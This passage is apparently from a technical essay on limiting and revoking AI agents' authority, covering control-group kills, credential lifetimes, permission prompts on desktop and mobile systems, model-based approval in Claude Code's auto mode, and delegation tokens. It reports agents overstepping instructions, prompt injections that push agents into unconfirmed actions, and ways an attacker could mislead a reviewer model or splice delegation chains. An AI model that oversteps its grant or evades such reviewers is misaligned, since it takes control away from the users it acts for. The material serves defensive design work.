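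Writing `1` to `cgroup.kill` kills every process in the group. An administrator could instead list the processes and kill them one by one, but a program might start new ones faster than the administrator could kill them. The patch that introduced `cgroup.kill` (Brauner, 2021) solves this problem by making the kernel mark the group before the killing begins. If a process in a marked group starts another, the kernel kills the new one immediately. The launcher can confirm that no live process remains in the group by checking that the `populated` value in `cgroup.events` is 0.

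Freezing is the better first response to a suspected attack because the agent's memory and open files stay available to an investigator, and the agent can continue if the alarm was false. But a frozen agent regains all its access when it resumes, and a process moved out of a frozen control group starts running again, so the agent must not be allowed to change its own control group.

Stop functions in agent software are weaker. A comparison in *Airlock* (2026) found that version 1.15.28 of the CrewAI framework had no stop function, while version 0.7.5 of Microsoft's AutoGen could cancel some tools but had to let others finish. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) traces such leftover work to the same cause as orphaned computations in distributed systems, a problem known for forty years. Killing the control group prevents leftover work by programs on the same computer.

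*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that when an agent is stopped, the harness also withdraw every open approval request. Otherwise Alice might click "allow" in an old window and set off the action after she has stopped the agent.

### What survives a revocation

The kernel checks a file's permissions only at `open`, so changing them doesn't affect files that are already open. Suppose the agent opens README.md for writing at 9:02, and Alice removes `drafter` from the file's access control list at 9:05. The agent can't open the file again, but it can keep writing through the descriptor it already has. Deleting the file doesn't stop the agent from writing either, because Linux keeps the contents until the last descriptor closes.

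SELinux partly prevents an agent from using files it opened before its access was revoked, because it checks reads and writes again if the policy or the labels have changed since the file was opened. Landlock doesn't, because a process can only add rules to itself, so the launcher can't tighten them from outside. The most dependable way to revoke access on an ordinary Linux system is to kill the agent's processes, which closes their files, and restart the agent with a narrower scope.

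If an agent has read Alice's login keys, removing its permission does not delete the copies in its memory, in the prompt or in any file it wrote. Alice can make those copies useless by replacing the keys, but she cannot replace a customer's medical history if the agent has copied that.

**Scheduled jobs.** Suppose that at 9:05 the agent adds a job to run nightly at 2:00. The scheduler starts the job in a new session, long after the launcher has killed the agent's control group. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that work an agent has already queued can still run after its task is cancelled, its process ended and its credential revoked. In the paper's scripted tests, a scheduled action took effect in all three runs that only cancelled the task or withdrew its authority at the source. It failed in both runs where the service receiving the work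 also rejected anything based on the withdrawn authority. These few runs prove that the gap exists but give little evidence of how often it matters.

A scheduler could apply the same rule by storing the delegation record with each job and checking, just before the job starts, that the delegation is still valid. Deleting everything connected to the agent would go too far because, as Zhu and Wang note, a shared program may also be working for someone else.

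Revocation can also arrive in the middle of an action. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a message whose delivery is uncertain because it was never acknowledged. Zhang's Agent libOS records each such action before it begins. If a crash leaves the result unclear, the system marks the action as unknown and doesn't repeat it automatically, to avoid sending the message twice.

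### Revocable intermediaries, leases and tickets

In 1974, David Redell described a way to revoke capabilities. Alice gives the agent a reference to an intermediary instead of to README.md. The intermediary holds the real capability and passes on the agent's reads and writes. When Alice switches the intermediary off, every copy of the agent's reference stops working, including copies the agent gave to sub-agents. This also solves the open-file problem, because the agent never has a descriptor for the file itself. However, every read and write takes an extra step, and Alice needs a separate intermediary for each permission she might want to revoke on its own.

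*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies a similar idea to parts of a task. In one example, a coding agent adds a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and then has to carry it over to `src/serialization.py`. The system, PORTICO, at first gives the agent access only to the first file and its tests. When the agent asks for the second file, PORTICO checks the request against rules written in advance and issues a handle, a reference that works only for this grant. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle. The agent can't regain access just by asking again, because a new grant requires an event such as a person's approval or a new phase of the task.

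In ten tests, the agent tried to reuse access that should have ended. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts, while an otherwise identical system without revocation allowed all ten. Both systems completed the same tasks, so revocation did not reduce usefulness here. But PORTICO controls only the tool calls that pass through it, and it depends on someone writing good rules for when each part of a task ends.

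A lease grants access for a limited time, so access ends without anyone having to revoke it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, nobody else can change that file without the computer's approval. If the computer crashes, the server waits for the lease to run out before allowing the change. An agent's access could expire in the same way unless someone renews it, even if the agent is cut off from the network or everyone has forgotten about it. Leases require the clocks on both sides to run at nearly the same speed.

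Kerberos, a login system that MIT developed in the 1980s, uses tickets that expire. After Alice logs in, a central server issues tickets for the other services she uses. Each service can check a ticket with its own secret key, without contacting the central server. This reduces network traffic, but the service will normally accept the ticket until it expires, even if an administrator has closed Alice's account. The default ticket lifetime on Windows networks is ten hours, which covers a working day but is far longer than most agent tasks need.

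### A ten-minute task with a one-hour credential

Suppose the agent works on the diagram from 9:00 to 9:10, but its credential for the project's server is valid until 10:00. The server checks every five minutes whether Alice has revoked the credential. The misuse window is the time between when the authority should end and when the server stops accepting the credential. Killing the agent doesn't shorten this window if an attacker has already copied the credential to another computer.

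The table gives the longest window for several designs. In the middle column, the task finishes at 9:10 and nobody revokes the credential. In the next column, Alice revokes it at the worst moment, just after the server has accepted or checked it.

| Design | Nobody revokes | Alice revokes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour credential, no checks | 50 minutes | 60 minutes | None |
| One-hour credential, check every 5 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 minutes | 12 checks an hour |
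| One-hour credential, check at every request | 50 minutes | Almost none | A delay for every request |
| Ten-minute credential, no checks | None | 10 minutes | Cuts off a task that runs late |
| Ten-minute credential, check every 5 minutes | None | 5 minutes | Checks, and cuts off late tasks |
| Two-minute credential, renewed four times | None | 2 minutes | Five credentials instead of one |

In general, a revocation takes effect within the credential's lifetime or the interval between checks, whichever is shorter. A credential that nobody revokes keeps working until it expires, however often it is checked. The simplest improvement to the original design is therefore for the launcher to revoke the credential as soon as the task finishes, which cuts the time it remains usable afterward from 50 minutes to at most 5.

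With checks every five minutes, an agent that makes one request a second could make up to 300 requests after its credential is revoked. Checking every ten seconds would reduce this to 10, but would raise the number of checks for each agent from 12 to 360 an hour. For 1,000 agents, that is an increase from about 3 checks a second to 100. The server also needs a rule for when a check gets no answer. If it continues to accept the credential, an attacker who blocks the checks can use the credential for its full hour. If it rejects the credential, a brief fault in the revocation service stops every agent.

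These figures hold only if a revocation reaches the component that enforces it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. The test system sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver had to forward it to four gateways that decided whether to allow tool calls. The researchers then cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver confirmed and stored the revocation, but its gateways still allowed all 112 calls they received, out of 225 in the whole system. The set-up fixed this share in advance, so it doesn't estimate how often revocation fails. In a further test with a live agent, 344 calls went through after the revocation, and 145 changes to files or databases followed. With the connection intact, the gateways refused every call.

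Liu and colleagues conclude that a system should report a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it is blocking calls and a separate check has found no new changes. Alice's screen should likewise not show her agent's access as ended just because the server has received her request.

### Renewal for long-running agents

Short credential lifetimes don't suit an agent that spends eight hours testing a large program, but an eight-hour credential would allow up to eight hours of misuse. If the launcher issues ten-minute credentials one after another, the agent needs 48 of them, and a renewal that fails at the last moment interrupts its work. Renewing them every five minutes takes 96 credentials but lets the agent keep working through an outage of up to five minutes. Misuse can still continue for up to ten minutes after a revocation.

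The agent must not be able to renew its own access; otherwise the expiry date would do little to limit that access. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock proposes checking each renewal against the limits set at the start of the task. A renewal can't restore access the system has since removed or extend the task beyond a fixed maximum. For sub-agents, *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that stay valid only while the parent agent regularly proves that it is still running.

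Automatic renewal works well against forgotten agents and stolen credentials. It does much less against prompt injection, because an agent following an attacker's instructions still looks busy and its parent is still running. If nobody notices the attack, the maximum lifetime eventually stops the agent. Alice could set this limit a little above the time she expects the task to take, and approve an extension if the task runs over.

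Killing an agent at the deadline while it is overwriting README.md could leave the file half-written. Tools such as `sed -i`, which rename a finished copy over the original, avoid this. The launcher could also stop issuing new work a minute before the deadline and let the current step finish. Freezing the agent instead of killing it preserves more of its progress while Alice decides whether to extend the task, although its network connections may time out.

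Another option is to save the agent's state and restart the agent later with a new grant. The saved state must not bring old permissions back. When Agent libOS creates a new agent from a saved one, it compares the saved permissions with the current ones and removes any that have expired or been revoked. If Alice revoked access to README.md at 9:05, an agent restored from a copy made at 9:00 would not regain that access.

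## Asking the user for permission

Rules written in advance can't cover every request. If Alice's agent runs past its deadline or requests a file outside its scope, most systems ask her, and her answer becomes the approval status in the delegation record. Her answer is worth recording only if it shows what she agreed to.

### What an approval must contain

Suppose the agent's window displays "Run `./build.sh`?" and Alice clicks "Allow". She has approved only a file name. The prompt didn't show that the script also overwrites `notes.txt`, and the agent could edit the script after she clicks but before it runs.

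| Part | What the prompt offered | What would count as authority |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Run `./build.sh` | Run this exact version of the script, identified by a digest |
| Target | Nothing | Write to README.md and `notes.txt` only |
| Duration | Once, or "don't ask again" | Once, within the next five minutes |
| Display | A line in the agent's window | A dialog that the operating system draws |

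A digest is a short value calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone edits the file. The system would have to compare digests just before starting the script, and a sandbox would have to enforce the list of targets.

How the permission prompt is displayed matters because the harness usually runs under Alice's account. On Linux desktops that use the older X11 window system, any program in her session can normally simulate clicks and key presses, so a command that the agent started could click "Allow". A program could also cover part of the prompt, so that Alice reads one thing and approves another. An operating system can prevent both by drawing the prompt in a separate process, keeping other windows off it and ignoring simulated input. Windows, for instance, can show administrator prompts on a separate desktop that ordinary programs can't reach.

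Even a genuine dialog may contain text written by the agent. If the agent says it needs a file "to finish the diagram", a prompt injection may have supplied that explanation. The dialog should therefore show what the system has established, such as the program and the file, separately from what the agent claims.

### macOS and the responsible app

Apple's consent system for macOS is called Transparency, Consent, and Control. It covers the camera, the microphone, screen recording, control of other apps and certain folders. When a program requests one of these, macOS takes three steps:

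1. A background service works out which app is responsible for the program.
2. The service looks in a database for that app's entry for this kind of resource. The entry holds the earlier decision and a requirement for the app's digital signature, so another program can't use the entry by copying the app's name.
3. If there is no entry, macOS shows a dialog and stores the answer.

If Alice starts a coding agent in Terminal, macOS normally treats Terminal as responsible for the agent and every command it runs. When the agent tries to open her Documents folder, the permission dialog shows Terminal's name and not the agent's. If she gave Terminal "Full Disk Access" last year for a backup script, the agent can read her mail without any dialog. A launcher can make a new program responsible for itself, which would give the agent its own permission entry, but Apple doesn't document the interface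 for this.

The entries are also coarse. One decision covers the whole Documents folder, while `.ssh`, where Alice keeps her login keys, isn't among the protected folders. Most entries never expire, but since version 15, macOS has asked again each month about apps that record the screen without using the system's window picker.

Password prompts can also show the user too little. *Making 1Password accessible to coding agents* describes running many agents on a Mac, each of which may need secrets from the password manager 1Password. When a fingerprint request appears, it doesn't show which agent caused it, which secrets would be released, or which command would receive them. The essay's solution is Agent Secret, a local program that displays these details before the user approves.

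1Password enrols each agent session of Anthropic's Claude separately and hides the credentials granted to one session from the others. It uses the operating system's signature check to verify the Claude app, but relies on the app to identify its own sessions correctly.

### iOS

On iOS, every app has its own sandbox, so an agent inside one app starts without access to other apps' files. Permission dialogs name the app and the resource and include the developer's reason for the request. The user can choose "Allow Once" for location and can share selected photos and contacts.

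Developers use Apple's App Intents framework to let Siri and the Shortcuts app perform specific actions in their apps. The app that carries out an action can ask the user to confirm it first. The app is well placed to ask because it has the details of the action. A banking app, for example, has the amount and recipient of a payment, while the operating system has only a request from one app to another.

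### Android's rules for agents

Android gives each app its own user ID, so each app is a separate principal. An agent can act in other apps by three routes.

| Route | Who may use it | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| App functions, which apps publish for agents to call | System assistants that Android authorises | Which agent may access which app |
| Computer Control, in which an assistant operates an app's screen | Assistants that the phone's maker has preloaded | Which apps the assistant may automate |
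| The accessibility service, built for people with disabilities | For autonomous agents, only verified accessibility tools, under Google Play's rules | Whether an app may use the service |

**App functions.** A calendar app might publish a function that creates an event from a title and a time. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, an app can always call its own functions, but calling another app's requires a privileged permission. An agent that Alice wrote herself can't get that permission.

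Authorised assistants often receive access by default, without the user deciding to grant it. Google's *AppFunctionManager* explains that in version 37.2 of the interface, the system grants "always allow" access unless the target app has declared that it supports user control. Google does this for compatibility, and users can restrict the access in settings.

If an app supports user control, the agent can open a session for it, which may bring up a consent screen, as described in Google's *AppInteractionManager*. According to Google's *AppInteractionSession*, consent can last as long as the session, and the system closes the session when it reaches a maximum lifetime. The agent therefore doesn't have to ask again if it needs the same app twice in one conversation, and consent expires even if the user forgets about it.

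Android also has a field for recording what triggered an action, which Linux lacks. Google's *AppInteractionAttribution* defines a record that attributes an action to a user's query, a task the user scheduled or something else, with an optional link to the original conversation. The assistant app creates this record itself, so the record's accuracy depends on that app. From Android 17, the system no longer gives the caller's name to the app that receives the call, according to Google's *android.app.appfunctions*, and Google advises developers to treat all callers alike. A banking app therefore can't apply stricter rules to an agent it trusts less, and has to rely on Android's own controls.

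Google's *Android Computer Control* describes how an assistant requests a session for up to six apps, which prompts Android to show a permission dialog. If the user agrees, the apps run on a virtual display in the background, where the assistant takes screenshots and simulates taps and typing. Only one session can be active at a time, and the user can take over. Android Authority reports that the user can approve one session or all future ones, and that the framework can keep the assistant from opening apps other than the one it is automating.

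These approvals apply to whole apps rather than individual actions. If Alice lets an assistant operate a café's app, the operating system treats an order for one tea and an order for fifty alike, so any check on individual orders has to come from the assistant. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini may hand control to the user to enter a password or finalise a transaction, and "aims to ask" before certain other actions. Google also warns that instructions hidden in an app could trick an agent into ordering without confirmation. The main weakness of this arrangement is that the program under attack also controls when the user is asked.

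**The accessibility service** lets an app read the screen and press buttons in other apps, so any developer could use it to build an agent without either privileged permission. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* forbids apps from using the service to plan and carry out actions autonomously, but allows fixed rules such as "if X happens, do Y". In the policy preview, Google (2025) gave an effective date of January 28, 2026, and argued that apps that act autonomously through the service can get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge.

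Google Play's policy doesn't itself block apps that users install from elsewhere, but Android 17 adds a technical barrier for people who turn on Advanced Protection, a set of stricter security settings. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) explains that Advanced Protection removes accessibility access from every app that isn't labelled as an accessibility tool. Together these rules protect users well, but they let Google and the phone's maker choose which agents can exist, a serious drawback for anyone who wants a different one.

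Users can review some of this afterwards. Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) describes a settings page for agents that can access information or take actions within apps. Mint's *Google rolls out Android 17 QPR2 for Pixel phones* reports that the page is in the stable version, which began rolling out on November 10. Bayton notes that Android blocks agent automation inside work profiles by default.

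### Permission by choosing a file

Permission can also follow from something the user does anyway. When Alice picks a file in an "Open" dialog, she has already indicated which file the app should use. Capability researchers call a system that turns this choice into a permission a powerbox. It works in four steps:

1. The app runs in a sandbox without access to Alice's files.
2. It asks the system to open a file dialog. The dialog runs as a separate process with Alice's permissions, so it can list all her files without revealing them to the app.
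3. Alice selects README.md.
4. The system gives the app access to README.md and nothing else.

macOS does this for sandboxed apps, and Linux does it for apps that use the Flatpak packaging system. In 2012, Franziska Roesner, Tadayoshi Kohno and colleagues extended the idea to resources such as the camera and location, under the name user-driven access control. An app includes a button that the system draws, and pressing it grants access for that purpose.

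Android 17's location button follows this design. Pressing it gives an app the user's precise location only while the app is open. Developers can style the button, but according to Google's *Request session-based location access with the location button*, the system limits the padding of its touch area so that an app can't extend the invisible part across the screen. A new contact picker similarly gives apps temporary access to only the contacts the user selects.

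A powerbox suits Alice's diagram task. She selects README.md in a dialog, the launcher passes it to the agent's sandbox, and no model has to predict what the task needs. For "tidy my invoices", she can select a folder. The method works less well when the agent discovers midway that it needs a configuration file, because the dialog then interrupts her like any other prompt. She still has to find and choose the file, which takes more thought than clicking "Allow". The dialog must ignore simulated input, or an agent that can operate the screen could choose for her. The agent could also fill README.md with nonsense, because her choice limits only which file it gets.

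### How often people read the prompts

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions when the user installed it. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17 percent of participants paid attention to the list, and that 3 percent of those surveyed online correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Android later switched to asking when an app first needs a resource, but a user's first answer doesn't suit every later use. In a 2015 study, Primal Wijesekera and colleagues recorded a week of phone use by 36 people, who said they would have blocked more than a third of apps' permission requests.

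Coding agents ask far more often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 percent. These rates don't prove that people have stopped reading, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of requests if only one in a thousand were harmful. It is more telling that the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Plans describe the work in words that users can judge, and they arrive much less often than commands.

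Anthropic also had a research company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused early in a session, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already seen at least 50 prompts. The testers were working in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than people are with their own files. The decline during the session is harder to explain by the test environment, and it is good evidence that each extra prompt makes the others less useful.

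Many users avoid the prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions. Other users create standing rules, such as one that allows any Python command. Such a rule permits almost everything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

A sandbox reduces the number of questions without this loss of protection, because the agent can work freely within fixed limits and ask only when it needs to cross them. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84 percent in its own use.

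### Approval by a model

A second model can also answer permission requests for the user. In August 2026, Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this "auto mode", Claude Code can read files and edit them within the project without review. The second model reviews most other actions, including shell commands, in two stages. In the first stage, it gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. In the second, it reasons at length about any action flagged in the first, and can still allow it.

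Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most needless interruptions but lets through more of the dangerous actions. Because there were only 52 cases, the true rate of missed overstepping could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

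The best argument for automatic approval is that people do the same job poorly. Auto mode blocked 937 of the experiment's 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed, so using both would have caught just 943. This comparison favours the model, because the commands were obviously dangerous to anyone who read them. Anthropic itself advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

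Its comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence, because users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves, and the two groups may have been doing different work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode.

The main argument against using a model as the reviewer is that an attacker who controls the agent can mislead it, for example by writing that the user had already agreed. Anthropic's reviewer therefore sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This removes the easiest ways to mislead the reviewer, and in Anthropic's tests the reviewer also caught more overstepping than one that read everything. However, if an agent tries to cancel "job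 abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. The agent also still writes the commands that the reviewer reads.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode's reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even without auto mode, an average of only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so this result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. The benefit of a reviewer is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with Codex's automatic review.

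In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of changes to a project, the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The user never named the action or its target, so the reviewer had to guess what the user had allowed, and it can guess wrong even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic found no change to the reviewer's instructions that fixed this problem without drawbacks that outweighed the benefit.

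Other systems predict how a particular user would answer a permission request. In 2017, Wijesekera and colleagues used Android users' past decisions and behaviour to predict their answers with 96.8 percent accuracy. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Yuhao Wu and colleagues reported 85.1 percent accuracy for AI agents' requests, and 94.4 percent when the model was confident. At the lower rate, an agent that makes 200 requests a day would get about 30 wrong answers.

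Accuracy is also a poor measure of a program that predicts users' permission decisions. If users approve 97 percent of prompts, a program that approves everything agrees with them 97 percent of the time and stops no attacks. A predictor trained on answers that people gave without reading the prompts would learn to reproduce those careless answers. Prediction is better suited to questions of preference, such as whether Alice minds sharing her calendar with a travel website, than to questions of safety.

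For most users, a sandbox combined with a reviewing model is now safer than repeated permission prompts, provided that fixed rules still block the worst actions whatever the model decides. The reviewing model enforces auto mode's ban on sending secrets outside, so that ban isn't a fixed rule, and the sandbox must also limit where the agent can send data. The user can then concentrate on plans and the few actions that can't be undone. If the model approves an upload, the delegation record should name the model and its version, because recording the approval as the user's would make her answerable for a decision she never saw.

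## Passing authority to other agents and remote services

Agents often hand part of a task to another agent or to a service on another computer. Suppose Alice tells her email agent to pay this month's invoice from Northwind if it is $200 or less. The email agent finds an invoice for $180 and asks her payment agent to pay it. The payment agent then presents Alice's bank with a token, a piece of data that proves its right to act. Each step passes on some of Alice's authority, so each needs its own delegation record.

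| Part | Hop 1: Alice to email agent | Hop 2: email agent to payment agent | Hop 3: token for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Email agent, run 61 | Payment agent, run 62 | Payment agent, run 62 |
| Delegator | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| Scope | Read the invoices folder; pay Northwind up to $200, once | Pay Northwind up to $200, once | Pay Northwind up to $180, once |
| Expiry | 10:00 | 9:30 | 9:10 |
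| Approval | Alice, at 9:00 | The same approval | The same approval |
| Trigger | Alice's command | Request from run 61 | Request from run 62 |

"Northwind" in these records should refer to an account number Alice saved earlier. If the agents took the number from the invoice, a forger could supply their own.

An agent can only pass on authority that it has, so the email agent in this chain must have the right to make payments, even though it reads text from strangers. Alice could avoid this by giving that right directly to the payment agent and letting the email agent supply only the invoice.

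### Rules for narrowing authority

Let Sᵢ be the scope at hop i, Eᵢ its expiry, Dᵢ its delegator and Aᵢ the agent that receives the authority. These rules apply from hop 2 onwards:

- Scope: Sᵢ ⊆ Sᵢ₋₁. An agent can pass on all or part of its scope but can't add to it.
- Expiry: Eᵢ ≤ Eᵢ₋₁. The authority at the end of the chain therefore expires at the earliest time in it, here min(10:00, 9:30, 9:10) = 9:10.
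- Delegator: either Dᵢ = Dᵢ₋₁, which keeps Alice, or Dᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁, which replaces her with the agent that passed the authority on. The system needs a fixed rule for choosing between them.

*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) proposes the same scope and expiry rules for requests that cross between companies. The final service must check every link in the delegation chain against the one before it. Suppose Alice allowed $200, the email agent raised the limit to $2,000, and the payment agent then lowered it to $1,500. A service that compared only the last two links would find a proper reduction, even though the limit was still above Alice's. Under Hassan's rules, one bad link invalidates the whole chain, and anyone who needs wider authority must ask the delegator for a new grant.

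Checking whether one scope contains another can be hard. Hassan treats permissions as plain strings that must match exactly, so a service would reject a change from `pay:northwind:200` to `pay:northwind:180`, even though the new limit is lower. Amounts need a separate numerical field with a "no greater than" rule, which the proposal allows people to register.

The subset rule also doesn't limit total spending. The email agent could pass its $200 limit to two payment agents, which could then spend $400 between them. The email agent also keeps the authority it passes on, so it could spend another $200 itself. Hassan acknowledges that the original credential stays valid and offers no solution. To enforce "once" and "$200", the bank or a trusted program on Alice's computer has to keep one count shared by all the records that descend from her approval.

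### Requests between agents on one computer

If the email agent starts the payment agent as a sub-agent, the new process inherits the email agent's user ID, login ID and sandbox. This satisfies the subset rule, but it gives the payment agent the same scope, including the invoices folder. To narrow that scope, the launcher has to add restrictions when it starts the sub-agent, which Landlock allows.

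The payment agent may instead be running already and receive requests through a socket, a channel between programs. On Linux, it can get the process ID, user ID and group ID of the connecting program from the kernel. If both agents run as Alice, the user ID is 1000, as it is for any other program she has started. If they have separate accounts, the user ID identifies the email agent but not its scope.

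A kernel that stored delegation records could supply a reference to the sender's record along with these numbers. The payment agent could then use the record, rather than the message, to learn who sent the message and why. As at hop 1, the launcher should check the rules and then write the record.

### Keeping or replacing the delegator

The payment for Alice's invoice should stay in her name. The bank can then apply her own limits as well as those in the record, and the payment stops if she loses access to the account.

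A background agent is a harder case. Suppose Alice set up an agent in March that pays her company's recurring bills every night. If she remains the delegator, the bank's log will show payments made in her name while she was asleep, and only the trigger will distinguish them from payments she requested that day. The bills will also go unpaid if she leaves the company.

If the agent delegates as itself, the payments continue, but it needs standing permission to pay every bill it might receive. It can then become a confused deputy if Bob persuades it to pay a bill he has no right to pay. The payment agent's record alone would not show which person was responsible.

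A sensible rule is that the person whose request caused an action remains the delegator, even if the request passed through several agents. An agent should delegate as itself only for work that belongs to the organisation, and its record should name the organisation and the employee responsible for the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, notes that an agent may switch between working independently and acting for a user, and that no popular protocol supports an agent that serves a team whose members have different permissions.

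### OAuth and token exchange

The bank can't read the delegation record in Alice's kernel. It receives a request over the internet and has to decide from the contents of that request whether to pay. Most online services handle this with OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving one program limited access to an account at another service. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of a calendar service that reads a user's itinerary from an airline. For Alice's bank, it works like this:

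1. The payment program sends Alice's browser to the bank's authorization server.
2. She logs in there and agrees to the access. The program never receives her password.
3. The server issues an access token to the program.
4. The program includes the token in each request, and the bank's payment service checks its scope and expiry.

A related standard, OpenID Connect, adds an ID token with information about the person who logged in. OAuth scopes are often single words such as `payments`, but the Rich Authorization Requests extension lets a client specify a payee and an amount.

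The access token from step 3 gives the program Alice's general permission to make payments. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, published in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a program trade such a token for one that suits a particular task. A trusted program on Alice's computer, a broker, could use it to carry her delegation record across to the bank. The broker would identify the payment agent through the kernel, look up its record, and send the authorization server two tokens. The `subject_token` represents Alice, and the `actor_token` represents the payment agent. In simplified form, the server might return this:

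```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "email-agent" }
  },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "payment",
    "payee": "northwind",
    "max_amount": "180 USD"
  }],
  "exp": "09:10"
}
```

RFC 8693 calls this delegation, because the token identifies both Alice (`sub`) and the agent acting for her (`act`). The standard also allows impersonation, where the token contains `sub` but no `act`. The bank then can't distinguish the agent from Alice, just as a kernel can't when the agent runs under her account. A delegation token resembles the compound principals of Lampson and colleagues, while an impersonation token resembles a single name. However, RFC 8693 gives earlier agents in a chain less weight than Lampson and colleagues do. The nested `act` entry for the email agent is only informational, and the bank must not use it when deciding whether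 to allow the payment.

The nested entries may also be false. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) describes a flaw called chain splicing, disclosed to the OAuth working group in February 2026. A compromised agent that works for both Alice and Bob could send a `subject_token` from Alice's task with an `actor_token` from Bob's. The server could then sign a token for a chain of delegation that never happened. The paper proposes a signed receipt for each hop, containing the identifiers of both tokens and both agents, to prevent an agent from combining tokens from different tasks.

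The bank also has to trust the broker's account of what is running on Alice's computer. Inside one company, a system called SPIFFE can give each program a short-lived cryptographic identity. South points out that this depends on controlling the computers involved, so it doesn't extend naturally to a bank that can't inspect Alice's machine.

### Proof of possession

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US standards agency NIST, warns that people often leave these tokens unprotected in settings files and logs, where an agent or an attacker can find them.

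Proof of possession prevents someone who copies a token, for example from a log, from using it without the matching private key. In DPoP, one version of this, the program creates a pair of keys, and the server that issues the token ties it to the public key. For each request, the program uses its private key to sign a short message containing the web address and the type of request. The service receiving the request checks that the signature matches the public key tied to the token.

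This doesn't help against prompt injection, because an agent under an attacker's influence can still request a valid signature. It also doesn't help if the thief can copy the private key, as any program running as Alice could if the key were in one of her ordinary files. The broker should therefore keep the key in a separate process or in the computer's security hardware.

### Tokens that can be narrowed offline

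Token exchange requires a request to the authorization server at each hop. Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens that the holder can narrow without contacting anyone. They use an HMAC, a function that computes a short tag from a secret key and a message. Nobody can compute the tag without the key, or work out the key from the tag.

Suppose the bank has a secret key K and issues a macaroon with the identifier `m7`. Each restriction, called a caveat, uses the previous tag as its key:

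- t₀ = HMAC(K, "m7")
- t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "payee = Northwind")
- t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "amount ≤ 200")
- t₃ = HMAC(t₂, "time < 9:30")

The payment agent receives the identifier, the list of caveats and only the last tag, t₃. It can add "amount ≤ 180" by computing t₄ = HMAC(t₃, "amount ≤ 180"). To remove the $200 limit, it would need t₁, which it can't work out from t₃. The bank starts from K, recomputes all the tags and accepts the macaroon if the last tag matches and every caveat holds. Since every caveat must hold, adding one can never widen the scope or postpone the expiry.

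A service needs the secret key K to check a macaroon, and anyone with K can also create one. Biscuit, a newer format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. Each block of the token contains a public key, and the token's holder uses the matching private key to sign the next block. Any service with the issuer's public key can check the whole token but can't issue new tokens. Biscuit also has a logic-based language for writing restrictions.

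Both formats enforce narrowing well but don't by themselves establish who the agents are. A macaroon's tags prove that someone added the $180 limit but not that it was the payment agent. Revocation is also harder. South notes that if Alice withdraws the email agent's access, there is no clear way to revoke the narrower tokens other agents have already derived from its token. The paper suggests limiting how many times a token can be used, which suits a single payment but requires the service to count uses. Token exchange simplifies revocation because one server issues every token, but each exchange takes time. The added control is worth the delay for payments, while offline tokens are better for many short, low-risk requests among sub-agents.

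### Proposals for agents

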